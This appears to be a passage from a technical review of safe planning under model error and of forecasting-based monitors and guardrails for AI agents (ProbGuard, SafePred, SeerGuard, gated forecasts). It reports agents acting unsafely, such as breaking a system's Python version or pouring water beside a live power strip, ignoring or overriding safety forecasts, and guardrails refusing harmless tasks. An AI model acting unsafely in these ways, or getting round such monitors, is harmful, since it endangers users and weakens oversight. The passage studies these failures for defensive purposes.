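A planner can prepare for model error by planning against a set of models or by keeping the system in states where the model is reliable. It can also react to errors during operation by widening safety margins after bad predictions or by refitting the model.

### Planning against the worst model in a set

Distributionally robust planning accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints under every model in a set around the estimated, or nominal, model. The set often contains all models within a fixed total variation distance, called the radius, of the nominal one. If a plan has a nominal violation probability of 1% and the radius is 4 percentage points, the worst-case probability is 5%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for average costs. To keep the true violation probability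 at most 5% with this radius, the planner accepts only plans with a nominal probability of at most 1%. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) uses a tightened limit of this kind because it takes less computation than the exact robust constraint.

The limit holds as long as the true model belongs to the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out that, under the same condition, a plan's value under the worst model is a lower bound on its real value. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those that meet the constraint in the worst case.

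Finding the worst model is harder for a sequence of decisions than for a single one. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Most methods avoid this by assuming rectangularity, which treats the errors at different states and actions as independent. This makes the planner more cautious. Suppose the analyst's agent knows that one of two databases is down today, but not which. Trying both always works, but a rectangular set that contains each outage also contains the model in which both databases are down, so the planner rejects this plan.

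In return, the plan is protected against some kinds of change. For a policy that depends only on the current state, Grand-Clément proves that an adversary who picks a new model from a rectangular set at every step does no more damage than one who picks once. The guarantee therefore holds however often or abruptly the transition probabilities change, as long as they stay within the set. For example, the outage could move from one database to the other between attempts.

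Whether they leave it depends on the radius. Engineers can choose the radius so that the set contains the true model with a stated probability, given the data. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (2023) does this for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a database lookup that either succeeds or fails, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that about 1,150 independent attempts are enough to put the true success rate within 4 percentage points of the observed one with 95% confidence. With 18,400 attempts, the radius shrinks to 1 point.

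If the success rate then falls from 75% to 50%, the true model is 25 percentage points from the old value and lies outside both sets. The extra data made the problem worse by shrinking the set around a value that no longer applied. The model-mismatch experiments in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) used a radius chosen to include the known true model. An operator doesn't know the true model, so can't choose the radius this way.

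If the set of distributions a planner guards against has a radius large enough to cover future changes, it may leave few permitted plans, especially when the acceptable risk is small. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) gives an example with 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. The smallest total variation set that contained them all had a radius of 24 percentage points. With that radius, a planner could guarantee a real risk of at most 1% only by accepting no risk under the nominal distribution.

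They recommend limiting the ratio between probabilities instead. In the same example, no event was more than 2.05 times as likely under any of the 25 distributions as under the nominal one, so limiting the nominal risk to 0.49% was enough. This requires a pessimistic nominal model. In the example, its standard deviation was 2.03, larger than that of any distribution in the set.

Stricter nominal limits also require more scenarios. The plan with ten adjustable numbers needed 953 scenarios for a 5% risk limit. With a radius of 4 percentage points, the nominal limit falls to 1% and the bound rises to about 4,760 scenarios. Heinlein and colleagues' result justifies substituting the stricter limit in any sampling bound of this type.

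Small errors also accumulate over a long plan here. With a 4-point radius at each step, a plan that looks perfectly safe in the nominal model could fail 87% of the time over 50 steps. Keeping the added risk below 4 points over the whole run would require a radius of about 0.08 points per step, which few engineers could justify from data.

### Staying where the model is certain

A single radius applies the same level of model uncertainty everywhere. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) estimate the uncertainty separately for each state and action, and keep the system where uncertainty is low. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven neural networks to predict the next state. The certain set consists of the states and actions for which the networks' predictions nearly agree.

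A safety filter then learns by trial and error inside the simulated model. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain. Any other step loses it 100 points and ends the simulation. A separate policy learns the task in the real environment under this filter. The new data enlarge the set of steps that count as certain, so the next version of the filter can be less restrictive.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, one with a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track, and one with a two-legged walker. Over ten runs of each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and no more than one per run with the cart. It also performed better than the other safety methods on the cart task and matched Lagrangian training on the walker. A similar method without any safety mechanism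 performed better than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

The failure counts exclude failures during initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps with the cart and 4 million with the walker to train its first filter, and the experimenters collected these data without safety constraints. The comparison methods had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that a real robot could learn safely from the start. Logged data from an existing controller could replace this initial collection if they covered enough different actions.

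The filter is meant to keep the system safe with high probability over a limited horizon, which averages 100 steps. That probability is calculated for the learned model, and it holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate in the certain set. Eisele and colleagues checked this accuracy for the first five models from one cart run, on two slices of the state space. Every state and action they tested in the certain set had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well outside the set, so the filter was more cautious than necessary.

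None of the reported tests changed the environment after training. If a familiar database doubled its price, all seven networks would still predict the old price, so their agreement would give no warning of the change, just as the ensemble gave none in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

A system can also leave the certain set by accident, for example when a gust of wind pushes a robot into an unfamiliar position. It then needs a backup controller that doesn't rely on the model. Dyna-SAuR doesn't have one, and its filter only learns to keep the system from leaving the certain set.

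### Widening margins after observed errors

Prediction errors can reveal a change that the model's confidence does not. Conformal prediction uses past errors to turn a forecast into an interval. If 90% of past cost forecasts were wrong by at most 2 dollars, a forecast of 6 dollars becomes an interval from 4 to 8. Intervals built this way contain the real cost about 90% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, so it fails when the distribution changes over time.

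Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the intervals after every observation. Let αₜ be the share of past errors that the interval at step t leaves out, so a smaller αₜ means a wider interval. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, η is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the real value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore undo the effect of one miss.

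For any sequence of data, the average miss rate over T steps satisfies

| (1/T) Σₜ errₜ − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη).

With a starting level α₁ of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.905 / 5, or about 0.18, so the miss rate could be as high as 28% and still satisfy the guarantee. After 10,000 steps, the miss rate must be within about 1.8 percentage points of the target.

The bound needs no assumption about how the world changes, because the update corrects αₜ whenever it leaves the range from 0 to 1. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval covers every possible value and can't miss, so αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. These corrections keep αₜ from drifting far, so the long-run miss rate has to match the target. The bound holds even for a useless forecaster, although many of its intervals may be too wide to help a planner.

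A larger step size adapts faster but makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is tightest when the step size is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal αₜ changes between steps, but nobody knows that change in advance. They used a step size of 0.005 to predict share price volatility. On the four shares they present, the adaptive intervals missed about 10% of the time throughout, while fixed intervals missed far more often in some periods, including the 2008 crisis for Fannie Mae. They chose those four from 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

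*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data, so the misses can come all at once. Suppose the agent's first 900 intervals are all correct and the next 100 all miss during an outage. The miss rate is exactly 10%. During the calm period, αₜ rises from 0.1 to 0.55, which narrows the intervals just before the outage, and it falls back to 0.1 only as the misses accumulate. Later savings can make up for a miss that means paying 2 dollars too much, but if the first miss deletes the only copy of a database, widening the later intervals can't restore it.

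*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the update to a safety filter. A neural network scores how safe each proposed action is, and the filter hands control to a learned safe policy when the score is too low. After each step, the method compares the predicted score with one calculated from the new state. If the predictions are repeatedly too optimistic, the method raises the minimum score for the next action.

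The method was tested on a simulated car that steers around two obstacles, with a target miss rate of 20%. In some tests, the car's speed or steering varied randomly in ways that never occurred in training. A second task, CarGoal, has more obstacles and more complex motion. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 600 for the car and 1,000 for CarGoal.

| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
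|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, both random | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal, 20% target | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |
| CarGoal, 10% target | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

The adaptive filter was safer in every test. With the car, it used the safe policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed-threshold filter, and still reached every goal. In CarGoal, the policy reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed-threshold filter, and 1.2 with the adaptive filter at the 20% target or 0.8 at the 10% target. Most of this drop came from adding a filter rather than from adapting its threshold.

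The formal guarantee explains little of this success. It limits the task policy's unsafe steps to 20% of all steps in the long run, or about 120 in a 600-step run, but the car had at most 20 unsafe steps even without a filter. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and they don't assume that the learned safe policy is actually safe.

They also count a step as unsafe when the network's own safety score is too low, rather than when the car hits something. The method checks its predictions against a score that the same network helps calculate. If the network fails to recognise a hazard, it may predict a high score before the step and assign a high score after it. The filter then detects no error, so it does not become more cautious.

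### Refitting the model during operation

Refitting can help much more than widening the margins if the unknown quantity stays fixed, because it corrects the wrong forecast itself. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the policy doesn't know which is which. A policy that ignores its experience can guarantee success only half the time. One that guesses once, observes the result and then sticks with the better action succeeds every time after the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, learning from the first result raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3. The first guess is still wrong half the time, so the method is unsuitable if a wrong guess is irreversible.

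When the environment changes, refitting also requires relying less on old data. Gibbs and Candès fit their volatility model to only the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, because older data can make its predictions inaccurate. The best window length depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose lookups succeeded 75% of the time for 1,000 attempts, then the rate suddenly fell to 50%. The table compares three ways of estimating the success rate.

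| Data used | Typical error before the change | Average estimate 20 attempts after it | Attempts until the average estimate reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 attempts | 9.7 points | 50% | 16 |
| Last 200 attempts | 3.1 points | 72.5% | 160 |
| All attempts | 1.4 points | 74.5% | 4,000 |

A planner can try to get both accuracy and speed by keeping all its data until it detects a change, then starting again, but detection also takes time. Suppose it discards the old data after three failed lookups in a row. At the new success rate this takes 14 attempts on average, but at the old rate it also causes a false alarm about every 84 attempts. Waiting for five failures in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 1,360 attempts, but raises the average delay to 62 attempts.

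If the success rate drifts gradually, no window removes the error, because a shorter window adds sampling noise and a longer one adds lag. When the rate falls by 0.01 percentage points per attempt, the best window is about 270 attempts, and noise and lag together come to about 4 percentage points. If the drift is ten times as fast, the best window is about 57 attempts and the error is 8.6 points. Choosing the best window requires knowing how fast the rate is drifting.

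Guarantees for constrained learning in non-stationary environments therefore have to limit the change. They usually assume a variation budget, which caps the sum of all the changes in the transition probabilities, rewards and side costs over the run. A single fall of 25 points uses as much of this budget as 2,500 falls of 0.01 points. The results typically bound the total constraint violation over the run, and the average violation per step vanishes only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of steps. Steady drift doesn't meet this condition. Robust planning instead lets the model change at every step but requires it to stay in the set. Past data alone can't establish either limit, because a stable history doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

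After the model is refitted, a planner that optimises at runtime can use it immediately, but a learned filter may need retraining first. Dyna-SAuR retrains its filter from scratch after each model update, which took about 40 minutes for the cart and seven hours for the walker on a high-end graphics processor. A cautious planner can also cut off the data needed for refitting. If it stops using an unreliable database, it gets no new results and can't detect that the database has recovered. It has to keep making occasional test calls, preferably when a failure would do little harm.

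### Events the model has no name for

Suppose the provider permanently locks the agent's account after too many automated queries, and the transition model has no state for this. The robust set in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* would not include the lockout, because every model in the set gives zero probability to any next state that the nominal model rules out. The ratio limit of Heinlein and colleagues would also exclude it, because the limit multiplies the nominal probability by 2.05, and that probability is zero.

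A total variation uncertainty set can cover an outcome missing from the model if the designer adds a catch-all outcome and counts it as a violation. If 300 calls pass without an unmodeled outcome, the designer can add one percentage point to the estimated risk of each call, because a 1% risk would usually have shown up by then. This works only while unmodeled outcomes stay as rare as before, and it doesn't help the planner decide what to do after one happens.

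The other three methods mostly respond too late. The predictions of an ensemble's members may diverge after the refusal message arrives, but by then the account is locked. Adaptive conformal inference widens its interval only after a miss. Refitting can't estimate the probability of a locked account until someone adds that state to the model. These responses are useful if the event can happen again and the first occurrence does little harm, as with a temporary outage.

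Reserves, reversible actions and human approval do better against the first occurrence because they work without a prediction of its cause. If the agent keeps 4 dollars for a compulsory payment, it can still pay after a price rise, a duplicate charge or a run of failed lookups, as long as these don't use up the reserve. But the reserve is useless if it is in the account that the provider locks, so it should be kept where the same event can't affect it. Keeping the old database after a migration protects against unforeseen faults if someone notices them before the agent deletes that database. Both methods continuously tie up resources, either money or storage.

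A person can recognise a danger that the model can't represent, such as an email from the provider warning that more automated queries will lead to a lock, but only if they see the email and have time to read it. Asking for approval before every lookup would make the agent slow and the approvals careless, so it makes more sense to ask only before irreversible actions whose possible loss exceeds the reserve. The planner still has to identify those actions correctly, and the agent would not ask before an ordinary lookup, even if that lookup turned out to lock the account.

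## How well can the behaviour of AI agents and their surroundings be predicted?

Predicting a danger several steps ahead requires a model of how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions and which actions the agent will choose next. Engineers can fit such a model to records of the agent's past runs, or they can prompt a language model to predict an action's effects. Fitted models can come with statistical guarantees, but these cover only situations like those in the records. Language models can make predictions about unrecorded situations, though their error rate on these is unknown.

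### A Markov chain fitted to past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe for the rest of its run. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The house has too many details to track, so an engineer picks a few yes/no statements that matter for the rule: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. Three statements give at most eight states, and the engineer removes any that can't occur.

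The monitor then counts how often the recorded runs moved from one abstract state to another. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at the start of 184 steps, and the stove was on after 31 of them, so counting alone gives that transition a probability of 16.8%. Counting alone would also give zero probability to any transition missing from the records, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add 1 to the count of every transition the engineer considers possible (Laplace smoothing). If three transitions are possible from this state, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or 0.5%. The added counts matter much more when data are scarce. In a state with five recorded visits and four possible transitions, an unseen one gets 1/9, or 11%.

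These probabilities define a Markov chain. The probability q of staying safe from a given state is the weighted average of q over the states that can follow, where q is 0 for the unsafe state and 1 for a safe finish. Suppose a robot in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off and finishes with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves the room. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.6. Then

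q(kitchen) = 0.8 + 0.2 · q(away) and q(away) = 0.6 · q(kitchen),

which gives about 0.91 in the kitchen and 0.55 away from it.

The monitor intervenes when q falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it lets the robot cook but intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. With θ = 0.5, it does nothing until the robot has broken the rule. An intervention either halts the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt that states the rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

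Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They fitted each chain to 30 recorded runs.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63 | 59.38 |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 |

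Halting at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but mainly by stopping most runs. Without monitoring, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so no run seems to count as both. If so, the strictest setting halted about 87% of runs, including 94% of those that would have been unsafe and 82% of those that would have succeeded. Halting 87% of runs at random would have left 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed. The forecasts therefore helped to choose which runs to stop, but they account for only a small part of the fall in the unsafe rate to 2.60%. Using the same forecasts to issue warnings worked better, cutting unsafe runs by about two thirds while preserving four fifths of the completions.

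The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. The monitor raised an alarm before each collision or violation. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also counted false alarms in separate runs that stayed safe.

| Threshold θ | Shortest warning (s) | Longest warning (s) | False alarms in safe runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
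| 0.3 | 0.01 | 15.84 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 23.02 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 38.66 | 100 |

The warning of 38.66 seconds is not evidence that the monitor can predict accidents, because the alarm also went off in every safe run. At 0.3, the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the accident. The shortest came 0.01 seconds before, but the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to calculate the risk.

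One left-turn scenario shows why the threshold matters. The estimated collision risk for a slow car was 47% with a clear road and 57% with a vehicle ahead that had right of way. A threshold of 0.5 separates these two states, but 0.7 triggers an alarm in both and 0.3 triggers one in neither.

### How many past runs are enough

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues aim to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. They report needing 185 to 1,016 runs to guarantee this for the single property that the monitor checks. The lower figure matches Hoeffding's inequality for estimating one probability directly, since ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) is about 184.4. With 30 runs, the same inequality gives an error bound of about 25 points.

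Their stronger guarantee covers a whole class of properties and doesn't treat unseen transitions as impossible. It requires the number of visits n to each state to satisfy

n ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2S/δ) · [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²].

Here ε is the permitted error, 1 − δ the confidence and S the number of states. The term m is the largest gap between one half and any of the state's estimated transition probabilities. B measures how strongly a small error in one transition can affect the long-run forecast. With B = 1, eight states and two equally likely transitions, the formula requires 343 visits.

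Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured values of B from 1 to 481 in the household chains and report that the stronger guarantee needs 530 to 100,000 runs there. The upper figure looks too low, because the requirement grows with the square of B and the printed formula gives more than 10 million visits per state when B is 481. In the driving chains, B is between 10 million and 100 million because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and a tiny error in the chance of leaving that state completely changes the forecast. The researchers settle for the weaker guarantee for driving. They acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for certification and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data.

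More runs can't correct a poor choice of abstract states. A robot that has been away for 30 seconds and one that has been away for nine minutes are in the same state, so the chain gives them the same risk. Adding the statement "away for five minutes" would separate them, but each new statement can double the number of states, and every state needs its own data. The guarantees cover only sampling error and assume that the abstract state contains everything from the past that affects the future. Smoothing doesn't help with an event that none of the statements describes, such as a gas leak.

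### When the agent or the monitor changes

A planner's transition model predicts the next state for each action separately, but the chain averages over the agent's choices:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. This makes the chain easier to fit, but a planner can't use it to compare actions. It can show that the robot is in danger, but not whether returning to the kitchen or switching the stove off remotely would be safer.

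The chain can also become wrong when only the agent changes. Suppose a new version of the robot's software leaves the kitchen half the time instead of a fifth. The true probabilities of staying safe fall to 0.71 in the kitchen and 0.43 away from it, but the old chain still gives 0.91 and 0.55. An operator who replaces the language model, rewrites the prompt or adds a tool may therefore need to record new runs.

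The monitor's warnings change the agent's behaviour too. Suppose a robot that receives a warning returns in time in 95% of cases. Its true probability of staying safe while away is then about 0.94, while the chain's estimate is 0.55. This error only makes the monitor too cautious. But if an engineer refits the chain to the monitored runs, the new estimate of 0.94 is above the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor stops sending warnings and the robot goes back to returning in time in only 60% of cases.

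Making "has received a warning" part of the state would prevent this. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collect all their runs before deployment and never update the chain, which avoids the problem but leaves the excess caution in place. A runtime planner that replaces the agent's actions would distort a chain in the same way.

### Language models as world models

Unlike the chain, a language model used as a world model can take the proposed action into account, and engineers don't have to define abstract states. However, *From Word to World* (2025) points out that the true state of a text-based environment contains more than the text the agent sees. For example, the analyst's agent may get the same message after a successful lookup whether the account is far from the provider's query limit or one call away from being locked.

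The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes language models that rely on prompting alone as unreliable simulators. In text games, even strong models had only modest success at predicting non-trivial changes exactly. They did particularly badly with arithmetic and with changes the environment makes by itself. In a test of multi-step predictions about physical surroundings, leading models did little better than chance, while humans were highly accurate. A planner can avoid the arithmetic errors by calculating the remaining budget in code and using the language model only for what code can't calculate.

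*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model forecasts to protect agents that operate a computer. In its motivating example, an agent changes the system-wide Python version to get one project running, which breaks other programs that need the old version. The predictor takes the screen contents, recent steps, task, safety policies and proposed action as input. It describes the immediate change on the screen and the action's longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle the agent couldn't undo. It doesn't simulate the later steps individually, because Chen and colleagues consider that unreliable.

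The predictor then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

SafePred, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor, raised a GPT-4o-based agent's compliance with the safety policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, and its task success from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests resistance to prompt injection, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and success from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that judges actions without forecasting, reached 93% compliance on both benchmarks, with success rates of 24% on OS-Harm and 76.2% on WASP. On OS-Harm, SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and took three times as long.

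These gains came almost entirely from immediate risks. The percentages are consistent with 100 OS-Harm tasks, 44 of which Chen and colleagues classify as involving long-term risk. The agent complied in 41 of those 44 tasks without protection and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on the long-term tasks as 35%, but that is also its rate for the whole benchmark. The other published figures imply that SafePred succeeded on 11 of the 44 tasks (25%), compared with 10 for the unprotected agent.

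A smaller predictor, trained on about 1,500 forecasts from larger models, reached 94% compliance but only 23% success. Its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so it could do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues found that small models without this training often misclassify reasonable exploration as dangerous.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a phone. Its model first vets the user's request. It then predicts a description of the next screen for each proposed action and labels the action safe or unsafe. The task ends if an action is labelled unsafe.

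The published SeerGuard results are combined scores, such as α times the share of risky tasks completed plus (1 − α) times the share of harmless tasks refused. With α = 0.8, this score fell from 0.347 to 0.135 for one agent. The two underlying rates can be calculated because the scores are given for several values of α. The table shows these rates for 150 risky and 100 harmless tasks, without SeerGuard before the slash and with it after.

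| Agent | Risky tasks completed (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43 / 13 | 0 / 17 | 42 / 34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 / 13 | 1 / 22 | 92 / 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46 / 16 | 0 / 26 | 93 / 69 |

SeerGuard prevented roughly two thirds of the risky completions. The two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks.

The forecasts were only moderately accurate. The model answered 76.2% of yes/no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for humans and 50% for guessing. In a separate test on 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, it detected 79.4% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. If only 1% of runs were unsafe in normal use, about one alarm in 50 would be correct. The model was given each complete run, so this test measured how well it recognises danger in hindsight rather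 than how well it predicts it.

Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better detection of danger. A model that other researchers had trained to predict phone screens answered slightly more next-screen questions correctly than the general model it was built from (71.4% against 70.2%), but it detected fewer of the unsafe runs (51.0% against 63.7%).

### Does the forecast itself make the agent safer?

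A guardrail might make an agent safer simply by interrupting it, whatever the forecast contains. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* by varying how much influence the forecast has. In the advisory setting, the agent can ask for a forecast and can ignore it. In the gated setting, a check blocks any action whose predicted risk is too high, and the agent has to propose another. The same language model normally serves as both agent and predictor.

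The table shows results without forecasts, with advice and with a gate, in that order. The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, which scores safety and completion from 0 to 100 in office-style workflows with rules on access and information. The household tasks come from IS-Bench, and the last column shows the percentage of runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

| Agent | Digital safety | Digital completion | Safe household success (%) |
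|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents on the digital tasks, although GLM and GPT completed noticeably less. On the household tasks it helped only Gemini. Advice had no consistent effect. The smallest differences may be noise, since Qwen's digital safety score without forecasts was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs. Gating used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without forecasts on the digital tasks and 3.15 times as many on the household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guardrail, criticises the overhead of having a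 language model look ahead before every action.

A forecast can help only if the agent requests it, and the agents requested one in 25 to 47 per cent of digital runs and at most 16 per cent of household runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks. In the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20 per cent.

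*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) found that many agents tend not to use a world model, and that this tendency is stronger in larger or more capable agents. Agents that did use one often simulated only a single future, overrode the result with their own overconfident reasoning, or failed to compare alternatives.

### Predicting risk several actions ahead

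Zhao and colleagues also used recorded runs to test how well seven predictors judged the risk of the current action and later ones, up to the sixth in the digital tasks. Several predictors detected a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If five actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the risky ones.

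Predicting a later risk directly and simulating the steps in between both had weaknesses, and neither was consistently better. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes such difficulties to the errors that accumulate in step-by-step forecasts and the many interacting changes that a direct forecast has to track at once. It proposes training a model to reason through the changes between steps, with a reward for each intermediate prediction.

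Some of the error at longer horizons comes from the agent's choices rather than its surroundings, because the correct answer for the third action depends on what the agent did in the recorded run. If the agent was equally likely to check a report or publish it with private details, no predictor could reliably tell which it would do. A planner that chooses the later actions itself doesn't have this problem, so its forecasts could be better than these results suggest. If the learned policy chooses them, as in a rollout, the planner also has to predict the policy's choices, which it can often do by running the policy.

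### What happens when the forecast is wrong on purpose

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts in the gated setting. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks.

| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Same verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
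| Inverted verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the persistent safety gains that agents don't use forecasts faithfully. The version with an unrelated explanation is weak evidence for this, because the gate still had the original verdict and could block the same actions. The original explanation seems to have mattered mostly for helping the agent find a permitted alternative, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it.

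With inverted forecasts, the gate blocked actions that the predictor rated safe and allowed those it rated risky, yet the safety score was the highest in the table. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this test but only 4.7 for completion, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. A high safety score alone is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail can predict danger. ProbGuard's strictest setting similarly owed most of its low rate of unsafe runs to halting.

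In the sandbox version, the system tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result. For Qwen and GLM, this was no safer than using the normal forecast. For Gemini, it raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7, so inaccurate forecasts had probably lowered that agent's scores. All three agents still committed violations. The sandbox checked one action at a time, so it couldn't show whether a permitted action would leave the agent without a safe way to continue.

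A household run shows how a gate can fail even after predicting the danger. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow this. The agent then proposed pouring again. Nothing had made the action safer, but this time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

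### Using these forecasts in an optimiser

None of these experiments tested a formal optimiser. The gates accept or reject one action based on one forecast. They don't search for a plan that works in several scenarios or require that a backup still be available after the action. A safety filter with a fixed rule against pouring water near a live power strip would have blocked the second attempt as well as the first, if its model recorded the strip as live.

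An agent's tendency to ignore or misread advice matters less when an optimiser enforces the constraints, because they apply whether or not the agent understands them. Inaccurate forecasts matter more, because the optimiser would enforce an inverted forecast as strictly as a correct one, and its search also favours plans whose danger the predictor fails to detect.

INTENT comes closest to combining a language-model forecast with an explicit calculation, but its budget limit doesn't depend on the forecast. Permission checks that use only past actions and the proposed action don't depend on a forecast either.

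A sandbox could also be more useful to a safety filter than it was to these agents. After trying the proposed action in the copy, the filter could run the backup script there too, and accept the action only if the script reached a safe state. Oh and colleagues used the same kind of check for a simulated car, with a learned fallback policy in place of the script. For software, this requires a copy that behaves like the original. An operator can copy a database or a set of files, but usually can't copy another company's payment system or the person who will read an email.
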